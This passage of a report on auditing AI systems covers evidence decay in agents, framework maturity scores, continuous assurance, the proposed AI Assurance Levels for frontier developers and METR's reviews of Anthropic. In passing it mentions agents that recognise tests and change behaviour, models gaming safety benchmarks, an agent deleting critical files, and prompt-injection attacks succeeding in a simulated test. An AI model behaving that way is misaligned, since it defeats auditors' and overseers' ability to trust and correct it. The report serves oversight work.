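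By June this may no longer be true, even if the developer has not changed the model. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls this problem "evidence decay" and describes three common causes. The agent's memory may have filled with feedback from a recruiter who prefers men, a search tool may have changed the information it returns about applicants, or the employer may have started using the agent for jobs the audit did not cover. The agent could still pass the test from March, because that test did not include its new memories, tools or tasks.

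The model may also change without the employer's knowledge. In *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider can replace a model while keeping its name. To the employer, the agent would still appear to work normally.

Even a recent audit finding may not reflect how an agent behaves in use. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), agents may behave differently when connected to other agents, and in the worst case may recognise a test and change their behaviour. The paper concludes that a single certification is not enough and that someone must decide when an agent has changed enough to need a new audit.

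It is difficult to decide which changes require a new audit. If every change did, the hiring agent might need an audit each time a recruiter gave it feedback. If only "major" changes did, the company could overlook a small change with a large effect. *Beyond Component Testing* bases the decision on the claim that the evidence supports, rather than on the type of change. For example, the employer could order a new test whenever the gap between men's and women's invitation rates exceeded a set limit, whatever the cause.

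There are also new schemes specifically for agents. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes AIUC-1, a 2025 certification scheme that combines independent audits with technical testing. It also includes a version of NIST's framework that the Cloud Security Alliance adapted for agents, and ten risks identified by the security organisation OWASP, one of which is tampering with an agent's memory.

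### A ladder for scoring frameworks

In their February 2026 review, Lupo and colleagues asked whether existing frameworks could support continuous assurance of AI agents. They narrowed 20,973 records down to 13 frameworks. As in Sewandono's search, many of the rejected papers were about using AI in audits rather than about auditing AI.

The researchers scored each framework separately on three subjects. Governance covers how it turns a general claim into risks, controls and pass marks. Operations covers the form of the evidence and how quickly it arrives. Audit covers how precisely the framework defines the steps from evidence to conclusion. Each score is a level on a six-step ladder:

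| Level | What the framework provides |
|---|---|
| 0. Ad hoc | No defined process |
| 1. Document-centric | Principles or checklists, with evidence in static documents |
| 2. Structured | Defined risks, controls, roles or stages, but mostly manual checks |
| 3. Machine-ingestible | Data formats or interfaces that let software handle some of the evidence |
| 4. Posture-ready | Reusable requirements, continuous evidence and automated checks |
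| 5. Ecosystem | Results that organisations can share, and audits that AI agents can run |

"Posture" is a term from cybersecurity for the current state of an organisation's defences, which software measures continuously. The scores depend on 22 yes-or-no questions, and a framework receives credit only for what it supplies. For example, it receives credit for providing a template for a list of risks, but not for telling a company to keep such a list.

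These are some of the results:

| Framework | Governance | Operations | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMACTR | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NIST's framework | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| capAI | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GAFAI | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Z-Inspection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ALTAI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hybrid-DLT | 0 | 4 | 0 |

SMACTR scores higher than NIST's framework on audit because its five stages and list of documents give an auditor a repeatable procedure. NIST's framework helps an organisation identify and measure risks, but gives an auditor no method for turning the measurements into a conclusion. NIST's framework scores higher on governance because it organises risks in more detail, while SMACTR relies mostly on the company's own principles. NIST's zero on audit is not a sign of poor quality, since the framework was never meant to be an audit procedure.

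Lupo and colleagues divide the frameworks into three groups. Process-heavy frameworks, such as capAI and GAFAI, define the steps of an audit but rely on documents. Principle-heavy frameworks, such as ALTAI and NIST's framework, describe risks or values without an audit method. Technical frameworks, such as Hybrid-DLT (which stores evidence on a blockchain), collect data continuously but do not define an acceptable result.

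The groups fit the scores poorly. The principle-heavy group is supposed to be strong on governance, but its average governance score is 1.0, compared with 1.7 for the process-heavy group. The paper classifies SMACTR as process-heavy in the text but as principle-heavy in the table of scores. The table also omits one of the 13 frameworks listed earlier in the paper and includes a similarly named work by different authors. The scores for individual frameworks are more useful than the groups because readers can check them against the frameworks.

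### Why the researchers' own framework came first

None of the 13 frameworks reached level 4 on all three subjects, but the researchers' own framework, Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP), did. The researchers designed the ladder, chose its questions and scored their own work, and they acknowledge that this could have favoured TAIP. They argue that their strict rules on evidence reduce this risk.

Those rules make generous scoring harder, but they do not address the choice of what to score. The ladder measures how ready a framework is for automation, not how well it helps auditors find faults. Level 4 on audit requires a formula that combines many test results into one, and such a formula is TAIP's central feature. A team using Z-Inspection could find a dangerous fault in every system it examined and never reach level 4, because people carry out the assessment.

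TAIP arranges an audit as a tree, with a general claim at the top, risks below it and tests at the bottom. Each test has a score between 0 and 1, and the score of each higher level is a weighted average of those beneath it. In the researchers' example, a fictional firm with 2,000 employees claims that its Microsoft 365 Copilot system protects data and resists attacks. Data protection has a weight of 0.6 and resistance to attacks 0.4, and the pass mark is 0.80 for each of them and for the overall claim:

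- Data protection = 0.35 × 0.78 + 0.35 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85
- Resistance to attacks = 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.77
- Overall = 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.77 ≈ 0.818

The 0.70 comes from a simulated attack in which three of ten attempts to insert malicious instructions into the system succeeded. The system therefore fails on resistance to attacks, but its overall result is "Green with Exceptions" because strong data protection raises the average. The firm claimed that its system resisted attacks and protected data, but the evidence supports only the claim about data protection.

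The failure stays on record and the firm has to fix it, but a manager who looks only at the colour could approve a system that three in ten attacks can manipulate. In their September 2026 paper, Lupo and colleagues changed the rules so that failing any mandatory part fails the whole claim, though the organisation still chooses which parts are mandatory.

### Continuous auditing in practice

A published method for continuous auditing now exists. In January 2026, ETSI, a European standards body for information and communications technology, issued *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). The specification can support self-assessment, third-party assessment or certification. It compares its method with a traditional audit step by step:

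| Step | Traditional audit | ETSI's method |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The auditor identifies them for each audit | The organisation sets them out in a formal document beforehand |
| Planning | The auditor plans the work and considers the risks | The organisation also turns the requirements into measurements that software can make |
| Evidence | Auditors interview people, observe work and read documents | Software collects measurements continuously |
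| Findings | Auditors judge the evidence | Software compares the measurements with set limits |
| Reporting | Auditors write a report at the end | Software updates the system's conformity status |
| Follow-up | Auditors check the corrections separately | The next measurements show whether the corrections worked |

ETSI states that the EU AI Act does not require this method, though ETSI expects future harmonised standards to call for continuous assessment. The specification is not a harmonised standard for the Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity.

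Someone still has to choose the limits, and if one is too lax, the software will apply it every day anyway. Evidence from real use is also limited. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tested the method in a proof of concept on one medical system that answers questions about images.

In their September paper, Lupo and colleagues test a narrower part of the problem, whether software can detect when old evidence no longer applies. They built a working version of TAIP around RepoAudit, an AI agent that searches code for bugs. A software company that uses RepoAudit's findings to decide whether to accept new code needs to know whether RepoAudit is still reliable.

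The researchers ran RepoAudit 80 times, 40 with each of two OpenAI models. When they switched models, TAIP withdrew the evidence from the old one and reported "Inconclusive". When they applied a stricter policy to unchanged evidence, the result changed from "Pass with Exceptions" to "Fail". Updating one result after a policy change took at most 1.1 milliseconds, and updating 1,000 took at most 1.62 seconds, well below the five-second limit they had set in advance.

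This is a useful safeguard against outdated evidence, but the reported times exclude the slow part, which is running RepoAudit and collecting new evidence. After a change of model, the company would have only an "Inconclusive" result until it ran new tests. The 1,000 results came from copies of a single set of evidence. The researchers did not measure whether RepoAudit found the right bugs, or compare TAIP with a manual audit.

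### The case for and against continuous evidence

The main argument for continuous evidence is that it can reveal problems between audits. A certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 may visit only once a year, and a hiring agent could start rejecting qualified women the day after the visit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that assurance should remain valid only while its assumptions hold, and that a material change should downgrade it automatically. Certifiers can already suspend a certificate, but only after they learn of the change.

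*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that continuous auditing needs new infrastructure, constant maintenance and technical skills that internal audit teams often lack. It also requires large amounts of sensitive data, which creates a security risk. For a small company with a low-risk tool, these drawbacks may outweigh the benefits.

Another objection is that the monitoring software needs auditing too. The paper on internal audit warns of an "infinite regress", in which each tool needs another to check it. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) adds that an AI agent that audits other agents is vulnerable to the same changes and failures. The paper's prototype had no independent check on its auditing agent, and the evaluation did not estimate how often the agent would miss problems or raise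 false alarms.

Changes in the monitoring software can also make trends misleading. Suppose a tool detects twice as many biased messages this month as last month. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) explains that a difference like this may come from a change in the detector, not in the system it monitors. The paper recommends recording the version of every auditing agent and prompt, and evaluating them regularly. A company could also run the old and new detectors on the same saved messages to see whether the detector caused the difference.

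Some important evidence does not come from measurements. Kim and colleagues, for example, needed interviews to learn why managers had pushed for an AI project, because no dashboard would have recorded their motive. Automated evidence can also weaken an auditor's independence if all of it comes from the company's own software. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that TAIP relies on the evidence it receives and cannot guarantee that the underlying controls work.

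These objections are a good reason to keep periodic audits, but not to reject continuous evidence altogether. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends checking each claim as often as the underlying facts are likely to change. An employer could compare the hiring agent's invitation rates every day and repeat the full bias test after each change to its model or tools. An independent auditor could visit once a year to interview recruiters and check that the monitoring software works, for example by testing whether it flags records from a deliberately biased agent.

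## Proposals for auditing frontier AI companies

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose models, and they keep secret much of what an auditor would need to know. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors proposed a system of audits for these companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An independent third party would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. The proposal focuses on companies that do not publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

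### Four kinds of risk

The audits would cover four categories of risk. Brundage and colleagues compared these with the safety policies of leading developers, two American state laws (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

| Risk | Example | Company policies | State laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Criminals use a model for a cyberattack | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered |
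| Unintended behaviour | An AI agent permanently deletes critical files | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered |
| Information security | A spy steals a model's weights | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

They also checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The only incidents that did not fit were those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car accidents, and those that caused little harm, such as invented citations in a textbook. This is a reasonable test of the list against known harms, but it cannot reveal harms that have not happened yet. The list deliberately omits gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills by leaving the work to AI.

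### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can be right about one model and still give a misleading picture of its developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- **Portfolio blindness:** the auditor tests the public chatbot and misses a riskier internal model with access to more tools.
- **Configuration drift:** the company loosens a filter or adds a tool after the test, although the model itself stays the same.
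- **Safe parts, unsafe whole:** a model refuses a harmful request in a chat, but contributes to the same harm as part of an agent that works through many small steps.
- **Mismatched security:** the company protects its public service well but stores the weights carelessly. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards.

The kind of system integration audit that Davis and colleagues describe might reveal an unsafe combination of parts, but it would not reveal a model that the company never mentioned.

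The auditor therefore has to examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so if a company cannot explain from its hardware records how a tenth of its chips were used in March, the auditor should ask whether it trained a model it has not disclosed. Interviews with staff can show whether managers follow the written safety rules when a release is late.

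### The suggested workflow

*Frontier AI Auditing* names seven steps for an audit, and its other recommendations supply most of the detail:

1. **Scoping.** A contract sets the scope, objectives and responsibilities. The auditor can also register the questions, measurements and criteria for success before seeing any results.
2. **Access.** The company provides models, records and staff under secure conditions, for example on monitored laptops or at its own offices. If it refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should count this against it.
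3. **Evidence gathering.** The auditor tests systems, reads documents and interviews staff. The company promises not to keep the test questions or train on them, and the auditor can add marked data to the tests to detect a broken promise later.
4. **Analysis.** The auditor compares the evidence with criteria from laws, standards, industry practice and the company's own policies.
5. **Verification.** The auditor confirms specific claims and checks that the tested system matches the one in use.
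6. **Continuous monitoring.** Software watches for changes that could invalidate the findings.
7. **Reporting.** The company can correct factual errors in the draft. Its board then receives the full report, as may regulators, and the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

This is similar to Lam and colleagues' criterion audit for hiring tools, but a frontier auditor would have more freedom to choose the tests and could widen the scope if a new problem appeared.

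### The four AI Assurance Levels

As in a financial-style audit, the level of assurance describes how much confidence readers can have in the conclusion. It is not a safety grade, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
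|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through its programming interface, and limited internal information about one system | The company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to models' inner workings, samples of training logs, internal safety documents and staff in several departments | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
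| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also surprise inspections and tamper-evident records from the hardware | Nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the system's designers |

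A company might claim that its new model cannot help criminals carry out novel cyberattacks, and that it followed its own safety rules before the release. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with such attacks. The auditor could still miss abilities that only a very skilled user can bring out, and would know nothing about models the company had not disclosed.

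At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun some of the company's tests and use records and interviews to check whether the company had followed the rules for this release. This could reveal that the company had reported only its most favourable results, but it would probably not uncover a sophisticated fraud.

An AAL-3 auditor would follow major training runs as they happened and compare them with records of computing power. The auditor could then report that the company had no undisclosed runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is for readers of an audit who assume the company is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety.

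They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, but concede that such a short engagement would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other fields. They recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is AAL-2, which they expected to become practical in early to mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. With large investments, AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though both dates are uncertain.

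The main difficulty at the higher levels is proving that nothing is missing. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an engineer can switch off a safety feature in seconds. Careful accounting for computing power could limit the size of a hidden training run. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model, but they need to become much more efficient. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried confidential testing in secure hardware, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

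Each level combines a typical length, depth of access and set of methods. Real audits are awkward to classify this way because an evaluator may have months of access to internal data but examine only one question.

### Two outside reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has published several reviews of the AI developer Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has three authors who work at METR, counts METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report with METR for that review.

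Two METR reviews of Anthropic from autumn 2026 had very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. Two weeks later, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

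| | Acceleration assessment | Misalignment review |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The speed of Anthropic's AI research and AI's contribution to it | One section of Anthropic's own report |
| Access | Internal data, about 15 interviews and the private version of the August report | The internal version of the August report only |
| Effort | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | "Relatively lightweight" |
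| Anthropic's rights | To redact any non-public information | To redact anything or veto publication |
| What Anthropic withheld | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Nothing from the review |

The details of staffing and interviews come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to METR's description in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the internal data covered training methods, computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

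The misalignment reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, so it set the scope of their review. For the acceleration assessment, METR made its own estimate from Anthropic's data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

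Some of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so readers who find the public evidence inconclusive have to rely on METR's judgement of the rest of the evidence.

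They can check little of that judgement. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

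The access still revealed something an outsider could not have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that research was moving 1.97 times as fast.

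In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Other developers have accepted reviews on negotiated terms. METR has tested internal models at OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR published.

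On 15 October, while METR was working on the acceleration assessment, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedded auditors as a simple way to monitor companies between formal audits, because US regulators already use them in large banks and nuclear power plants.

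### What the law requires

In January 2026, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was the closest thing to a legal requirement for outside review. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that sign the code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, if they can find any. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

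A developer can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act, but this is weaker than a legal presumption of conformity, which comes from harmonised standards. The code is not a harmonised standard, so Brundage and colleagues go too far when they write that signing and complying with it gives a developer that presumption.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address some of the same risks. But Brundage and colleagues found few substantive standards in existing regulation, which generally required companies only to have some kind of safety and security policy. They want governments to require frontier audits when buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. Legislators could then extend the requirement to all developers above a certain threshold, and require higher assurance levels from those above a second, higher threshold.

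Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge rather than a law, in which developers committed to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

A duty to hire an evaluator does not specify what the evaluator must do. *Frontier AI Auditing* found no generally accepted criteria for frontier audits that were detailed enough to use. The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, addresses part of this problem. It covers matters such as disclosing the evaluator's identity, conflicts of interest and limits on access and publication, but leaves evaluators free to choose their methods.

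### Payment and independence

An auditor who relies on a developer's fees has a reason to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this conflict of interest and cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to prevent enormous frauds. Under their proposal, fees could not depend on the audit's result, lead auditors could not directly own shares in the developer, and people moving between developers and audit firms would have to wait before working on related audits.

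Another safeguard would limit the share of an audit firm's annual fees that can come from one client. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15%. If all clients paid equally, a firm would need at least ten of them to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. There are so few frontier developers that an audit firm would probably need other clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, which would weaken the protection.

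They would prefer that audited companies not pay their auditors at all. Insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy could pay instead. They do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would rule out payment from the audited company.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, although it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Critics say the lack of payment does not make METR independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.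 In Gyges's view, the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to decline the work.

METR's record partly answers the concern about capture. In May 2026, it published a review finding that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The review criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey, among other faults. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish this. But Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement is a weakness, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may soften their findings to protect future access. Public reviews cannot show how often this happens.

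### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff, and the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff.

That may be enough for occasional reviews. METR's acceleration assessment took about 2.5 people eleven weeks, or roughly half a working year for one person. AAL-3 would be far more demanding, since it requires several audit organisations to stay with each developer for years.

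Brundage and colleagues reply that nobody needs every skill, because a lead auditor could hire specialists in biology or computer security and take responsibility for the whole audit. They also propose training academics, accrediting auditors at several levels, and letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. Auditors may need some legal protection, because a developer could sue over an honest but damaging report. These measures would take time, and a company that had to find an auditor immediately might settle for a poor one.

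### Secrecy and standards set too early

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or help somebody steal a model. Brundage and colleagues answer that financial auditors and companies planning mergers already handle very sensitive information. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, or each see only part of the secret material. An arbitrator or a standards body would settle disputes about redactions.

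This protects the developer better than it informs the public. In the acceleration assessment, Anthropic decided what to redact. METR could describe the redactions and disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, but readers could not examine that evidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for the investigation, and he supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving regulators the full report in some cases, which would at least let someone other than Anthropic and METR check METR's reasoning.

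Secrecy also makes it harder to develop good standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a safety benchmark only because it learned to game the test in training. If researchers cannot see the evidence behind an evaluator's judgement, they cannot work out which methods should become standards.

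Brundage and colleagues share the concern about rigid rules, since AI can change within months while standards often take years to develop. They would fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change. An oversight body modelled on the one for US financial auditors would set general standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Manheim and colleagues propose an audit standards board with a similar purpose. This is a sensible way to keep bad tests from becoming permanent, but it does not answer Cotra's main point. An oversight body could tell auditors to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system, but researchers would still have to find a reliable way to measure it.

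## What a process model must add to become a certifiable standard

The frontier workflow and the process models of 2018 to 2022 describe what an auditor does and in what order. A certifier needs more than that, because it must be able to refuse a certificate and justify the refusal. Three documents that ISO and IEC wrote for certification in general show what is missing:

- ISO/IEC 17007 gives advice on writing requirements that people can check. ISO/IEC (2009) published the first edition, and ISO/IEC (2026) replaced it in February 2026.
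- ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 17067 explains how to set up and run a certification scheme. The first edition dealt with product certification. ISO/IEC (2025) drafted a second edition for schemes of every kind, and ISO/IEC registered the final draft for approval in May 2026.

No single document lists all nine additions below, but each follows from at least one of the three.

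The first principle of ISO/IEC 17007 is to keep the requirements for an object separate from the rules for assessing it. Sampling and test methods may accompany the requirements, but the choice of certifier and the design of the certificate belong elsewhere. According to ISO/IEC, this separation lets companies that don't want a certificate use the requirements and makes it easier for regulators to cite them. ISO/IEC 42001 is written for the company and 42006 for its certifiers, whereas a process model usually mixes requirements with assessment rules.

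### Four additions to the requirements

1. **A defined object.** The standard has to make clear what will receive the certificate. Clark's audit follows a machine-learning project from its business purpose to deployment, so a certifier could take the object to be the model, its data or the bank's way of working. Each choice leads to a different audit.
2. **Requirements that a company can fail.** In the 2018 edition of its Directives, the rules for drafting its own standards, ISO/IEC allows only requirements that somebody can verify objectively. It bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong". SMACTR's principle of justice would not survive this rule without a more exact definition.
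3. **Limits, or a rule for setting them.** ISO's *Conformity assessment for standards writers* advises drafters to give each test method limits for acceptance and rejection, along with the acceptable uncertainty of measurement. Where no single number suits every company, the standard can specify how to derive one. Drafters need not invent every test. Agarwal and Nene list several published methods, including ISO/IEC TS 4213 for the performance of classification models and ISO/IEC 24029-2 for the robustness of neural networks.
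4. **Rules for evidence and sampling.** The draft of 17067 recommends defining when the assessment needs a sample, who may draw it and how. It also recommends deciding whether a certifier may rely on earlier results, such as tests that the company has already done.

### Five additions to the scheme

5. **A decision rule.** ISO/IEC calls the decision "the defining activity of conformity assessment". The scheme needs categories of nonconformity, deadlines for correcting them and consequences for missing the deadlines. Somebody must also review whether the evidence was good enough to support a decision.
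6. **Competent and independent auditors.** The scheme can require certifiers to follow ISO/IEC 17065, which covers their competence, impartiality and consistency. It should also settle whether they need accreditation.
7. **A defined certificate.** The certificate must identify its object unambiguously and have a period of validity. An enforceable agreement should control how the company uses it in advertising and what happens when it expires.
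8. **Surveillance and withdrawal.** The scheme should fix who repeats which checks and how often, and how far the object may change before it needs a new assessment. Surveillance can be continuous and automated. If a company or certifier uses AI for the checks, the people who made the tool or who are responsible for its use still count as performing them.
9. **An owner.** Somebody has to maintain the scheme, review it periodically and hear complaints that certifiers cannot resolve. ISO/IEC recommends that the owner be a legal entity with stable funding and enough insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities. ISO does not take on this role for its own standards, although IEC runs schemes for some electrical products.

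The scheme owner must also decide how much detail to prescribe. According to the draft of 17067, general rules suit more situations, but certifiers may then do very different work for the same certificate. Detailed rules make certificates more comparable but may exclude useful products and delay improvements. In New York's hiring audits, auditors could do very different work because the city fixed one measurement and left them to choose much of the data.

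### Turning a data question into a requirement

Clark's data-preparation phase contains no check for the auditor, but an invented example shows how to add one.

Suppose a lender trains a loan model on applicants' incomes. Some applicants report weekly pay and others monthly pay. The lender must first convert everything to monthly pay, then subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, as Clark describes. If the mean is £2,500 a month and the standard deviation is £1,000, an applicant who earns £500 a week should have this value:

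- Monthly pay = 500 × 52 / 12 ≈ £2,167
- Standardised value = (2,167 − 2,500) / 1,000 ≈ −0.33

If the lender forgets the conversion, the value becomes (500 − 2,500) / 1,000 = −2. The model then trains on a record that makes an applicant slightly below the average look extremely poor.

An auditor who asks whether the team prepared its data correctly will probably hear that it did. A testable requirement would be:

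*For each released model, more than 99% of the income values in the training data shall match the applicant's monthly income, calculated from the original application and standardised, to within 0.01 standard deviations.*

The 99% is the limit, and the 0.01 is the tolerance for rounding. Anyone with the applications and the prepared data can do the calculation. This satisfies the second principle of 17007, that suppliers, customers and independent bodies should all be able to assess conformity.

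The other rules might look like this:

| Part | Rule in the example | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The lender's process for preparing income data for its loan models | Standard |
| Evidence | Original applications, prepared data and the code that connects them | Standard |
| Sample | 628 records drawn at random by the auditor from the latest model's training data | Standard |
| Acceptance limit | At most two wrong values; a missing application counts as a wrong value | Standard |
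| Major nonconformity | Three or more wrong values; no certificate until a new sample passes | Scheme |
| Minor nonconformity | One or two wrong values; the lender corrects them and explains the cause | Scheme |
| Trigger for re-audit | A new source of applications, a change to the conversion code, or an internal check that finds an error rate of 1% or more | Scheme |
| Certificate | Names the process and states that it does not cover the fairness of loan decisions | Scheme |

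The sample size follows from the risk of a wrong decision. If a share *p* of all the values is wrong, the chance of finding at most two wrong values in a random sample of *n* is approximately:

P(pass) = (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + [n(n − 1) / 2] p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

With 628 records, a lender with an error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing, and a careful lender with an error rate of 0.1% has a 97% chance. The auditor could get the same protection against bad data from only 299 records by allowing no errors, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also about 5%. But the careful lender would then fail 26% of the time. The scheme owner has to decide whether reducing these unfair failures justifies checking another 329 records.

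Suppose the auditor finds five wrong values, four of them for applicants with weekly pay. The auditor records a major nonconformity, citing the requirement and the five records. The lender discovers that its new mobile app labels all pay as monthly. It corrects the app and the data, retrains the model and checks its other models for the same mistake. The auditor draws a new sample of 628, finds one wrong value and accepts the lender's explanation for it. Eight months later, the lender starts taking applications through a price-comparison website. This is a new source, so the certifier must test the process again before the certificate can cover models trained on those applications.

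Even this requirement can miss errors that affect few applicants. If only 1% of applicants have weekly pay and the conversion fails for a fifth of them, the overall error rate is 0.2%, and the lender will pass about 87% of the time. The scheme could catch such errors more reliably by requiring a separate sample for each pay period.

The requirement is also narrow. Correct incomes do not make a loan model fair, and the requirement does not apply to data without incomes, such as a hospital's X-rays. Converting all of Clark's audit into a certifiable standard would take many such requirements, and most would suit only one sector.

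### Why not test only the finished model?

ISO and IEC generally prefer requirements for results over requirements for methods. In the Directives' example, a standard for tables should set tests of strength and stability instead of requiring four wooden legs. Drafters should usually leave out the manufacturing process and specify tests of the final product.

For an AI model, that would mean dropping the check on incomes and testing the loan decisions. But ISO/IEC makes exceptions for products such as pressure vessels, which may need inspection during manufacture. Manheim and colleagues make a similar case for AI, comparing it with medicines and nuclear power, where the final result alone does not show whether something is safe. They note that tampering with training data can leave no visible trace in the finished model. A check on data preparation is therefore defensible, but it should supplement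 tests of the model.

A scheme can call for both product and management system checks, even though ISO's drafting rules forbid a product standard from making conformity depend on a quality management standard. Under those rules, a standard for CV-screening tools could not require a management certificate. In one type of product scheme described in the draft of 17067, certifiers can take samples from the factory or the market, assess production and audit the management system. For a CV-screening tool, the factory sample might be the version awaiting release and the market sample the version employers use.

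What a scheme certifies also determines how much surveillance it needs. A certificate for one fixed version of a model needs no surveillance, because it covers only the version the certifier examined and not later ones. A certificate for a continuing process needs periodic assessments of the process and audits of the management system.

### How far the existing models have to go

The table compares four process models with the combination of ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006:

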